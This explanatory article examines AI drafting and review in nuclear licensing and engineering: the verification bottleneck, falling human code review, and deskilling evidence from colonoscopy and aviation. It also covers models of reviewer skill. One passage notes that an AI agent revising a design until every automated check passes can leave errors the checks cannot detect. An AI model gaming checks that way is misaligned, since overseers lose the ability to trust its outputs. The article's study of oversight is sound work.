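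Senators at the May hearing also asked about the plan to reuse safety data from the Department of Energy. NRC chairman Ho Nieh promised no "rubber-stamping", but said the agency would not repeat fuel tests the department had already done. FedScoop reports that Nieh did not directly answer how the agency would judge whether the department's data were valid. Not repeating good tests is sensible, but if a tool like Gordian copies a mistake from the department's documents into an NRC application, the NRC will catch it only if its staff re-examine that part instead of relying on the earlier approval.

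### AI agents on both sides

Dave and colleagues at Argonne and Idaho national laboratories propose automating much of the exchange between developers and the NRC. Each side would have AI agents that can search its private documents. The agents would send each other questions and answers through a neutral computer system that keeps a permanent record of every message.

The amount of human control depends on the type of message. The agents settle routine factual questions themselves while a human monitors them (human on the loop). Legally binding steps, such as a formal request for additional information, need a named person's signature (human in the loop).

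The researchers tested the idea in a mock review of software that detects faults in a sodium test loop at Argonne. They built the agents for both sides. In the first exchange, which took less than two minutes, the regulator's agent asked for the fault detector's settings, received them, asked how well the detector had performed in tests and accepted the answer. In the second, the agent asked twice about the software's validation and was told that the test reports had not undergone an independent quality review. It drafted a formal request and stopped for a person to approve it.

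The second exchange is encouraging because the agent identified a real gap and passed it to a human. But the developer's agent had disclosed the gap, and the test didn't show what would happen if an answer were wrong.

The first exchange includes an answer that an expert might have questioned. The developer's agent said that a detector analyzing 100 seconds of data at a time, with a 1% chance of a false alarm, would produce less than one false alarm a day. But if the detector makes one decision every 100 seconds, it makes 864 a day, and 1% of those is about nine false alarms. There may be a good explanation, since the result depends on how often the detector makes a decision. The regulator's agent did not ask for one, and the exchange was recorded as resolved.

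Dave and colleagues recognise that a permanent, signed record can still be false, so they would require agents to trace each binding statement to a source. This would help against invented facts but not against mistakes that both sides make (common-mode errors), which are more likely if the sides use similar models.

The projected savings depend mainly on assumptions. Dave and colleagues estimate that answering 4,000 questions now takes 42 months and costs about $89 million, and that their system would cut this to 15 months and $21 million to $44 million. Their middle scenario assumes that agents would replace 95% of human work on routine questions and 55% on completely new problems. They chose these percentages themselves, drawing on published research about productivity, and the mock review did not test them.

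*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) compares a projected $28 million with the $500 million that NuScale spent, which would be a saving of 94%. Compared with the researchers' own baseline of $89 million, the saving would be 69%.

They also found that 95% of 1,236 documents from past reviews had no "blocking issue", meaning a wait for something from outside, such as data from a supplier. They treat this as a sign that agents could handle many of the exchanges, but a question with no blocking issue can still take a specialist weeks of analysis.

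### Do engineers find hazards by writing about them?

The most fundamental objection to AI drafting is that a developer may get an acceptable licensing document without understanding the plant's risks. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, argue that the main purpose of producing these documents is to make sure the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control those risks.

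Suppose a design description says that two backup cooling pumps are independent. An engineer writing about the pumps has to explain why one fault can't stop both, so the engineer traces their power supplies and discovers that both cables run through the same cabinet. An AI tool working from the design description might write that the pumps are independent and cite the description.

Guerra and Khlaaf write that developers identify hazards during the safety assessment, and that the documents record the resulting understanding. They stop short of saying that engineers find hazards by drafting. In practice, assessment and drafting overlap, because engineers often discover that they can't justify a claim only when they try to explain it in writing. But the distinction matters for judging the trials. Gordian converted an analysis that experts had already written, and the Idaho tool worked from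 existing hazard studies, so in both cases people had already done much of the work that Guerra and Khlaaf want to protect.

The objection will be stronger if developers start using AI for the original analysis. The Department of Energy told Nuclear News that it intends to use AI for first drafts and move its experts to refining and reviewing them. It also hopes to use Gordian's approach to write preliminary safety analyses, the kind of document that experts supplied in the trial.

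The department replies that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate", and argues that Gordian can spot inconsistencies that might survive several rounds of human review. The second point is good because a tool that compares every mention of the two pumps across thousands of pages might find the shared cabinet before any engineer did. The slogan is less convincing. Experts remain at both ends of the process, but the department assumes that someone who reads an analysis will understand it as well as someone who wrote it.

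Guerra and Khlaaf also expect thorough checking of AI drafts to take longer than writing the documents without AI. Their main evidence is a 2025 study in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools. Programming is a different task, and the tools have improved greatly since. The Idaho analysts, who worked with an actual safety document, expected to save time even with an old model, but they were estimating the effort to finish a chapter, not to find every error in it.

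### What the trials have not measured

None of these trials measured what share of errors reviewers catch. The Gordian and Idaho reviewers reported the problems they noticed, but nobody knew how many they had missed.

The trials also had no human-written draft for comparison. Engineers make mistakes in first drafts too, including copying wrong numbers from older documents. Nobody can tell whether Gordian's draft was safer or more dangerous without knowing how many errors a team of engineers would have made in the same 208 pages.

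Research on safety arguments in other industries has the same gap. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a 2025 review by NASA researchers that found no studies of how automation affects the people who supervise this kind of work, or of the costs of different ways to produce and assess the arguments.

The NRC could collect some evidence without a special experiment. It already records every formal question it sends to developers, so it could compare the number and seriousness of its questions about AI-drafted and human-drafted chapters. Developers would have to say which chapters AI had drafted. The comparison would show errors that the developer's reviewers missed and the NRC's reviewers caught, but not those that both missed.

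## How does the work of checking grow as AI produces more?

Suppose an engineering office takes 100 hours to draft a safety document and 20 hours to check it. An AI tool cuts the drafting to 5 hours, so the total falls from 120 hours to 25, and the office can produce 4.8 times as many documents in the same number of hours. Even if drafting took no time, each document would still need 20 hours of checking, so the gain couldn't exceed sixfold.

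The office gets the 4.8-fold gain only if most of its drafters become reviewers. Suppose it has 25 drafters and 5 reviewers, and each person works 1,500 hours a year. Before AI, they complete 375 documents a year. With AI, the same 30 people could complete 1,800, but 24 of them would have to review and only 6 would draft. Some of the drafters may not know enough to review other people's work.

Suppose the office now produces 1,125 documents a year but keeps five reviewers. They still have 7,500 hours a year, enough to check 375 documents at 20 hours each. They can either check 375 documents fully and leave two thirds unchecked, or check all 1,125 and spend only 6 hours 40 minutes on each.

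Which choice is safer depends on how much a short check finds. Suppose 10% of documents contain a serious error and a 20-hour check catches 80% of them. Before AI, 7.5 errors a year got through on average. If the office now leaves 750 documents unchecked, 82.5 get through. If reviewers instead check every document but spend a third as long on each, and catch half the errors, about 56 get through. But if they need most of those hours to understand the document, and catch only 20%, 90 get through. Spreading the time evenly lets fewer errors through only if the short check catches more than about 27% of them.

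A more accurate AI could make up for this. With a detection rate of 50%, the number would return to 7.5 if only 1.3% of the drafts were wrong.

### Why some outputs take longer to check than others

The example gives every document the same 20 hours. In practice, a short output can take longer to check than a long one.

The work of checking can grow faster than the number of changes, partly because parts of a design affect each other. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* gives the example of a rerouted pipe. The new route changes how much pressure the pipe loses, which can change how hard the pump must work and what size of control valve the pipe needs. The drawing shows one changed line, but the reviewer has to check the pump and the valve too. When many changes arrive together, they could also affect each other. Ten changes form 45 pairs, and 30 changes form 435.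 Somebody has to know which of these pairs interact, even though most won't.

A number without a source also takes longer to check, because the reviewer has to find out where it came from or calculate it again. The same problem arises with AI agents that work for hours and make many decisions, such as which requirement to follow when two conflict. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer checking a small code change that has passed its tests. The record may not show whether the tests covered the relevant behaviour or which of the agent's decisions carried the most risk. Nobody can inspect everything in a large system, so the reviewer won't have this evidence unless the software around the agent records it.

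Reviewers learn what a particular colleague tends to get wrong, and they lose this advantage when the draft comes from an AI tool they don't know. They may not know the subject well either. Engineers who answered a survey for *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) often used coding agents for work in unfamiliar code or technologies. Of 67 answers about what lost them time, 49% described wrong or poor output, some of which had looked right, and 18% mentioned the effort of checking. A few engineers found that checking could take more time than the agent had saved. However, 51% of technical users said agents reduced their mental load, while 31% said agents increased it.

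Harder problems probably widen the gap between getting an answer and being sure of it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three small surveys of students and staff, in which people became less confident that they could prove an AI's answers correct on difficult problems.

Some outputs are quicker to check than others of the same length. If a proof is machine-checked, a reviewer only has to read its specification. Checking 50 valve procedures that share a template takes much less than 50 times as long as checking one, but a mistake in the template affects all 50.

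Finally, it matters how long an error stays hidden, which can be seconds for code that won't compile and years for an emergency procedure.

### The argument that checking will fall behind

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put this delay at the centre of an economic model. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result:

cost to automate = task difficulty ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

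cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

Computing power and knowledge grow quickly, so the cost to automate keeps falling. The cost to verify falls only if experts gain experience or errors become visible sooner. Experience takes years to build, and Catalini and colleagues expect it to decline as AI takes over the work that juniors used to learn from.

In the model, a firm automates a task when AI costs less than a person. The firm can afford to check the result only if the check costs less than its "verification budget", the most it is willing to pay. As AI gets cheaper, more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. The firm may still use AI for these tasks because it keeps the savings while others bear much of the harm if something goes wrong.

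Hiring more experienced experts may not lower the cost of verification. If an expert with twice the experience charges 2.5 times as much, verification costs 25% more under the formula, even though the expert works faster.

The formula probably exaggerates the effect of delay. If an error in one procedure would show up at the next quarterly test, and an error in another only in an accident ten years later, the formula makes the second procedure 40 times as expensive to verify, though a reviewer wouldn't spend 40 times as long reading it. Catalini and colleagues get this result because they count the whole time someone is responsible for an undetected error. But engineers check whether a cooling system is adequate by simulating an accident, which can reveal the error within days.

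A more general objection is that checking also gets cheaper as automated checkers improve. Catalini and colleagues accept this, but they argue that using AI to check AI will also create false confidence, because both can make the same mistakes (common-mode errors). They assume this effect is large and don't measure it. They also don't estimate the two cost curves from data, so the widening gap follows mostly from their assumptions about how fast each cost falls.

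The model is still useful for working out how checking could keep up. The office in the example produces three times as many documents, so its reviewers have to work three times as fast without missing more errors. If new tools cut a full check to 6 hours 40 minutes, the five reviewers can handle all 1,125 documents, but at 10 hours per check, 375 documents still go unchecked.

### What happened to review at a software company

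In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that developers have accepted into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

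| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

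The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. By a rough estimate from the combined figures, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. People therefore did more careful reviewing, but it covered a much smaller share of the code. A reviewer who approved without comment may still have read the code carefully and found nothing to say.

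He and colleagues found clear signs of a bottleneck in human review. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored spent about 20% longer in review than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Among those that received a human comment, the slowest tenth had taken more than about 63 hours from first draft to completion. That threshold rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company reduced its overall delays by letting more changes skip this queue.

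The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is the study's best evidence that less human review did little harm, but it has several possible explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught as many errors as people used to, or the changes that skipped human review may have been the safe ones. Human comments may have improved the code in ways that rarely prevented a reversal. Or the code may have problems that a count of reversals misses, such as bugs that nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

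Review has similarly declined in open-source projects, although not everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for those with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few very productive people probably caused most of it. Among people who ran fleets of AI agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%. Their rate was already low before they used agents, so the agents can't explain all of the difference between this group and others.

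### More code, but not many more releases

If checking limits output, a large increase in code should lead to a much smaller increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers saved 180% more sets of code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases, which are versions packaged for users.

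Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, such as review, coordination and design decisions. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for this later effort. By their estimates, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only about 59% if the effort at that stage stayed the same. This ceiling is lower than the sixfold gain in the office example because the drafters there could move to checking.

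The study supports the idea of a bottleneck after the code is written, but it doesn't show how much of the bottleneck is checking. Developers also have to decide what to build and make the parts work together. Other explanations are possible too:

- AI tools write longer code, so the number of lines overstates how much useful work they do. This can't explain the gap between saved changes and releases.
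- Releases come later than code, and the effect on releases was still building up over the 30 weeks after adoption.
- A team that publishes once a month can put three times as much into each release without publishing more often.
- Demand may be limited. The number of new iPhone apps rose from at most about 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but new apps attracted no more use in total.

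Demirer and colleagues also expect the gap to narrow as AI takes over later stages. Agents that work alone already write both code and pull requests.

Neither study covers infrastructure, where errors can be harder to undo. A software company can often reverse a faulty release within minutes, but a plant may discover that a pressure vessel was wrongly specified only after it is built. A nuclear plant also can't skip the independent design checks that the NRC requires. If AI triples the number of designs, the plant's reviewers will face longer queues or have less time for each design. The rise in approvals without comment at the software company is therefore the more relevant warning, because a plant can formally meet a requirement for independent review with a signature from someone who barely had time to read the design.

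### What can five reviewers do with 1,125 documents?

*Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* proposes several layers of automated checks before an engineer sees a design. The simplest confirm that each file has the right format, and others that a valve on the piping diagram also appears in the instrument list and the 3D model. Further checks cover physical limits, such as whether mass and energy balance, and safety rules, such as the distance between hazardous equipment. If a check fails, the AI agent revises the design and tries again. Other agents may then comment on qualities that are hard to turn into rules, such as whether a layout is easy to maintain. An engineer then decides whether to authorise the change.

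If these layers saved 12 of the 20 hours, reviewers could check 937 documents a year instead of 375. However, automated layers let through any error that no rule covers. If an agent revises its design until every check passes, the remaining errors will mostly be ones the checks can't detect, so the engineer has fewer errors to find, but harder ones. Under the proposal, each change would list which checks ran and which did not, so the engineer would at least know where to look. The proposal describes an illustrative workflow, not a working plant, and one of its two authors runs a company that develops this kind of software.

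Drafts that link to their sources save time in a different way. In the same proposal, the size of a pipe links to the flow rate that determined it, and the flow rate links to the operating conditions the plant has to handle. A reviewer can follow the links instead of searching, and if the conditions change, software can list every item that depends on them. The links don't reveal a missing hazard or a correct number used in the wrong role, such as the safety limit that Gordian could confuse with an operating range.

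Reviewers can also rank documents by risk. If the office gives 125 critical documents 30 hours each, it has 3 hours 45 minutes left for each of the other 1,000. The section 50.59 process at US nuclear plants already works somewhat like this, since only about one change in a hundred reaches a full evaluation. Jarmak applies a related principle to code, giving each check to the simplest mechanism that can do it and leaving the rest to people.

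Ranking lets through dangerous errors in documents that looked harmless. This is most likely when the same AI writes and ranks a document, because the misunderstanding that caused an error may also hide its risk. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and track the code that people no longer look at. An office could also move a few randomly chosen low-ranked documents into the critical group to find out how often the ranking is wrong.

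Random sampling is a good way to measure the error rate but a poor way to stop a rare, dangerous error. Suppose the reviewers fully check a random 375 of the 1,125 documents, and 5 of the 1,125 are dangerous. The sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of the five, so the office would probably learn that the batch contains dangerous errors. But on average, more than three of the five would be among the unchecked documents. Even if the reviewers never missed an error and found none in the sample, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.8%, or about 6 of the 750 unchecked documents. Sampling works best when the office can hold back the whole batch until the sample has been checked, and check the rest if the reviewers find an error.

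The remaining option is to limit output to what the reviewers can handle. Catalini and colleagues derive a limit of this kind from the amount of harm an organisation is willing to accept. In simplified form:

maximum output = acceptable number of harmful outputs ÷ (share unchecked × share of unchecked outputs that are harmful)

Suppose the office is willing to tolerate at most 2 harmful documents a year, leaves half of its documents unchecked, and 1% of the unchecked ones are harmful. It can then issue up to 400 documents a year (2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.01)). If better tools let it check three quarters of its documents, the limit rises to 800. This calculation counts every checked document as harmless, so the real limit should be lower. The office also has to estimate what share of unchecked documents are harmful, which it can do only by checking a sample of them.

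A strict limit lets through no more errors than before, but it delays useful documents, including ones that would fix a known hazard. If the office limits the number of documents, authors may also put more into each one, so the office should instead limit the hours of checking it accepts.

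## Do reviewers keep their skill when AI does the routine work?

Limiting the amount of checking protects reviewers' time, but reviewers also have to stay good at checking. Many engineers learned to recognise a bad design by producing designs themselves, and regular practice maintains that skill. If AI takes over the work that gave them practice, they may gradually lose the skill, a process psychologists call deskilling.

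### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators can lose their skill when routine work is automated. Engineers automate as much of a job as they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. The operator then stops practising the skills that routine work used to exercise and spends much of the shift monitoring, which is exhausting. When the automation fails, something unusual has often happened, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day but has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that people who back up an automated system need more training than people who do the work by hand.

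The argument applies to checking as well as to operating. Suppose an AI tool drafts a plant's procedures, an automated checker reviews them, and engineers read only the few drafts that the checker flags. The plant plans to have its engineers review every draft if the checker becomes unavailable. But the better the checker has worked, the less practice the engineers have had at reviewing.

A reviewer can miss an error without having lost any skill, for example by deferring to the AI or not knowing what was happening in the plant that day. To find out whether skill has declined, researchers have to test reviewers without the AI, ideally before they start using it and again some time later.

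### What happened to colonoscopy without AI

The best-known test of this kind is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but they used it only on some days. The researchers could therefore compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

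Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The rate fell at all four centres, and the difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

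Other explanations remain possible because the researchers did not randomly assign who was exposed to AI. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 (including those with AI) after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways the records don't show. The two centres with the highest detection rates before AI also had the largest falls, which may reflect regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three months. This is a weaker explanation for a fall at all four centres. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

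The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. A change in the patients, or a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for, could have lowered both rates. Under either explanation, a trial that compared only the later examinations (25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it) would have made the AI look helpful.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. If the doctors were paying less attention, rather than forgetting what an adenoma looks like, they should recover soon after they stop using AI.

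Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before the endoscopists used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the table's rates are comparable only within a row.

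| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group was significantly worse after AI than before it. Rates fell for three of the six experienced doctors and rose for the other three. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, so any loss of skill may be temporary.

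But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss of skill. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. AI also made no significant difference to these doctors' performance while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), ran for three years at a single centre in Japan. It compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 similar ones without it. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Developers of the AI also took part in the study, according to an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and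 not deskilling* (2025).

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese study detected 31 invasive cancers without AI but only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. Henry and East suggest that AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the cancers were about 2 centimetres across on average, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the patients probably differed in some way the study had not measured. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, even though the overall detection rate fell. A plant that counts only how many errors its reviewers find could similarly miss a change in how serious those errors are.

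In a letter published under the Polish study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that "skill reallocation" may be happening. They write that doctors who no longer search every image for growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter, and argue that this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses and that trials should now test whether the effect is real.

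The colonoscopy evidence therefore suggests that doctors' unaided performance may drop while they are using AI for other patients, but it provides little evidence of a lasting loss. It is also a mild test of Bainbridge's argument, because the doctors still steered the camera and looked at the screen in every examination, so they kept most of their practice. An engineer whose AI tool writes the whole first draft of a safety analysis loses much more practice.

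### Which skills pilots keep

Airline pilots have worked with extensive automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, and all had received considerable training in flying and navigating without modern automation. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to stay in practice, but none practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer.

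The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well. They had more trouble with the mental tasks usually left to automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next step and recognising a failed instrument.

The pilots' altitude errors illustrate the difference. When they flew an arrival by hand, without the autopilot's guidance display, along a route already in the computer, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, and those errors averaged 732 feet. When they had to navigate without the computer, they strayed that far in 5 of 32 cases, and those errors averaged 4,686 feet. An error that large probably comes from losing track of an instruction rather than from clumsy flying.

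Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep their cognitive skills better if they actively follow what the automation is doing. With the autopilot on, 20% of the thoughts pilots reported when asked at intervals were unrelated to the flight, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without guidance. Their performance on the cognitive tasks was linked to how much their minds wandered when they used automation. By the same logic, an engineer who works out what a pump's flow rate should be before reading the AI's figure may keep more skill than one who only looks for obvious mistakes.

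Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. They describe an older experiment that measured this loss. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported that they had trained pilots to a good standard, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures, mental arithmetic and ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

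Recent practice also seems to matter more than a long career. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2016 study in which Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent flight practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. The study doesn't prove that practice caused the difference, because pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often. But it is a good reason not to assume that an engineer with 25 years of experience can still do a check they last did by hand five years ago.

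The results for pilots are worrying for reviewers, even though the pilots' hand-eye skills survived, because checking a safety document is almost entirely cognitive work. Gan and Gan also cite a 1998 review of research on forgetting, which found that unused cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones.

### The missing control-room measurements

Nobody appears to have published comparable measurements for control-room operators. The experiment with a simulated formaldehyde plant lasted less than an hour per person, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill. US rules require licensed reactor operators to stay in practice, but records of shifts worked do not measure how well someone detects a fault without help.

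Reactor operators may be less vulnerable to deskilling than pilots or endoscopists in one respect. They already learn to handle most emergencies in simulators, because real emergencies are too rare to learn from, so automating routine work would not remove that practice. Engineers who check designs and procedures usually have no such simulator and get most of their practice from ordinary work. Deskilling may therefore be a greater danger for these engineers than for operators, although no published measurements test this.

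### Why a careful organisation may let skill decline

An organisation could respond to these risks by paying for more practice and training. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, use a mathematical model to work out how much practice and training an organisation would choose to pay for. They focus on verification capacity, the ability of an organisation's people to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated checker.

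In the model, reviewers detect errors by combining three sources of evidence:

total evidence = basic evidence + verification capacity + automated checker

Basic evidence is evidence that people without special training could use, such as a simple test. Verification capacity fades without practice or training, both of which cost money. More evidence of any kind raises the detection rate, but only slightly when the rate is already high.

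A better checker therefore makes human skill less valuable while the checker works. Under the paper's formula, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, raising verification capacity from 2 units to 3 increases the detection rate by about 12 percentage points when reviewers have no checker, about 7.5 points with the weakest of the paper's three checkers, and about 0.1 points with the best. The training costs the same in each case, so an organisation that weighs its cost against the errors it prevents will buy less training as the checker improves.

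This can happen even in a careful, far-sighted organisation. Gan and Gan assume that the organisation knows skill will fade, knows how often the checker fails and bears all the harm from missed errors. It keeps some skill as insurance against an interruption, but that insurance is worth less when the checker usually works. In the main example, the checker is unavailable 20% of the time in the long run, but after a period in which it works, there is only a 3% chance that it will be unavailable in the next. The model doesn't fix the length of a period, which could be a week or a quarter.

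The table shows what happens in Gan and Gan's simulation when the checker fails after working for a long time. They chose the parameters for illustration.

| Automated checker | Routine practice kept | Verification capacity | Detection with checker | Detection when it first fails | Detection 5 periods later | Detection 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
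| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker misses fewer than 1 error in 100 while the checker works. When the checker fails, the reviewers miss almost 79 in 100, only slightly fewer than the 87 that people with no specific training would miss. Training resumes at once, and after ten periods the organisation has nearly caught up with the one that had the weakest checker.

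The best checker is still worth having on average. Over a long simulated history, the organisation that has it misses 8.8% of errors, while the organisation with the weakest checker misses 15.0%. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3% and the other misses 23.0%. The overall figures assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. If about 40% of errors occurred during interruptions, instead of 20%, and neither organisation changed its training, the two would miss about the same share overall. That could happen at a plant where one software change both introduces errors and disables the checker.

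An organisation keeps even less skill if it doesn't pay for all the harm its mistakes cause. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that pays for 30% of the harm keeps a verification capacity of 0.57 instead of 2.46 and detects only 23% of errors when the checker first fails. Making it pay for all the harm would bring detection back to the 50% in the table, but not to the 75%. A regulator that wants a higher detection rate during an interruption has to require it, because a lower rate may be cheaper even for an organisation that pays for all the harm. In the simulation, guaranteeing that at least 50% of errors are detected at all times costs the organisation with the best checker about 15% more, and the other two nothing extra.

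The length of interruptions also affects when an organisation has reason to train its reviewers. A checker that fails on random days, one day in five, and one that fails for ten weeks in a row each year are both unavailable about 20% of the time. When failures are random, a failure today doesn't help predict one tomorrow, so the organisation has equal reason to train on any day. When failures are long, it has more reason to train once one has begun and less reason beforehand. A plant can therefore infer little about how ready its reviewers will be from a supplier's promise of 80% availability.

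### How much skill to keep in reserve

The recovery in the table is probably too optimistic, because new training in that simulation takes effect in the next period. An engineer may take years to become a competent reviewer. Until then, the organisation has to rely on the skill it already has, which may continue to fade. Gan and Gan give a rule for how much it needs at the start:

starting capacity = required capacity ÷ (share that survives each period)^(periods until training counts − 1)

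Suppose the organisation needs a verification capacity of 1, loses 10% of its capacity each period, and starts training people when the checker fails. The training adds no capacity until four periods later, so the organisation must make the present decision and the next three with the capacity it already has. To have 1 left for the last of these decisions, it needs 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372, when the checker fails.

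| Time since the checker failed | Starting with 1 | Starting with 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 periods | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 period | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 periods | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 periods | 0.729 | 1.000 |

An organisation that starts with exactly what it needs falls short after one period. If training needed eight periods to take effect instead of four, the organisation would have to start with about 2.09 times what it needs (1 ÷ 0.9⁷).

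Trainees already on their way reduce the reserve needed. If they add 0.1 to capacity in each period, they replace the 10% lost from a capacity of 1, and no extra reserve is needed. Checking by hand during the interruption is also practice, so skill may fade more slowly than the rule assumes.

The example's loss rate and training time are hypothetical. The rule is useful mainly for identifying what an organisation needs to find out. A plant that plans to "retrain if necessary" should know how long retraining takes and how many errors its reviewers will miss in the meantime.

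### Measuring skill with seeded errors

To use the rule, an organisation has to measure verification capacity. It can take a set of documents it has already verified, add errors to some of them, and ask reviewers to check the whole set without the automated checker.

The result is a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. These depend partly on how suspicious the reviewer is, so psychologists combine them into a sensitivity index called d-prime, which measures how well someone can tell faulty cases from clean ones:

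d-prime = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.282 and 5% becomes −1.645.

Suppose reviewers catch 50 of 100 seeded errors and wrongly flag 5 of 100 clean documents. Their d-prime is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. If they became more suspicious and caught 79 errors but flagged 20 clean documents, four times as many as before, their d-prime would stay about the same.

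Gan and Gan measure verification capacity as the square of d-prime, minus the score of people without the relevant training. In their simulation, the organisation with the intermediate checker has a d-prime of 1.645, which gives a square of 2.71. Subtracting the untrained score in their example, 0.25, leaves a verification capacity of 2.46.

To catch 90% of errors without the checker, at the same false-alarm rate, the organisation needs a d-prime of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. Squaring this gives 8.56, and subtracting 0.25 gives a required capacity of 8.31. That is about 3.4 times what the organisation has, for a catch rate only 1.8 times as high (90% instead of 50%).

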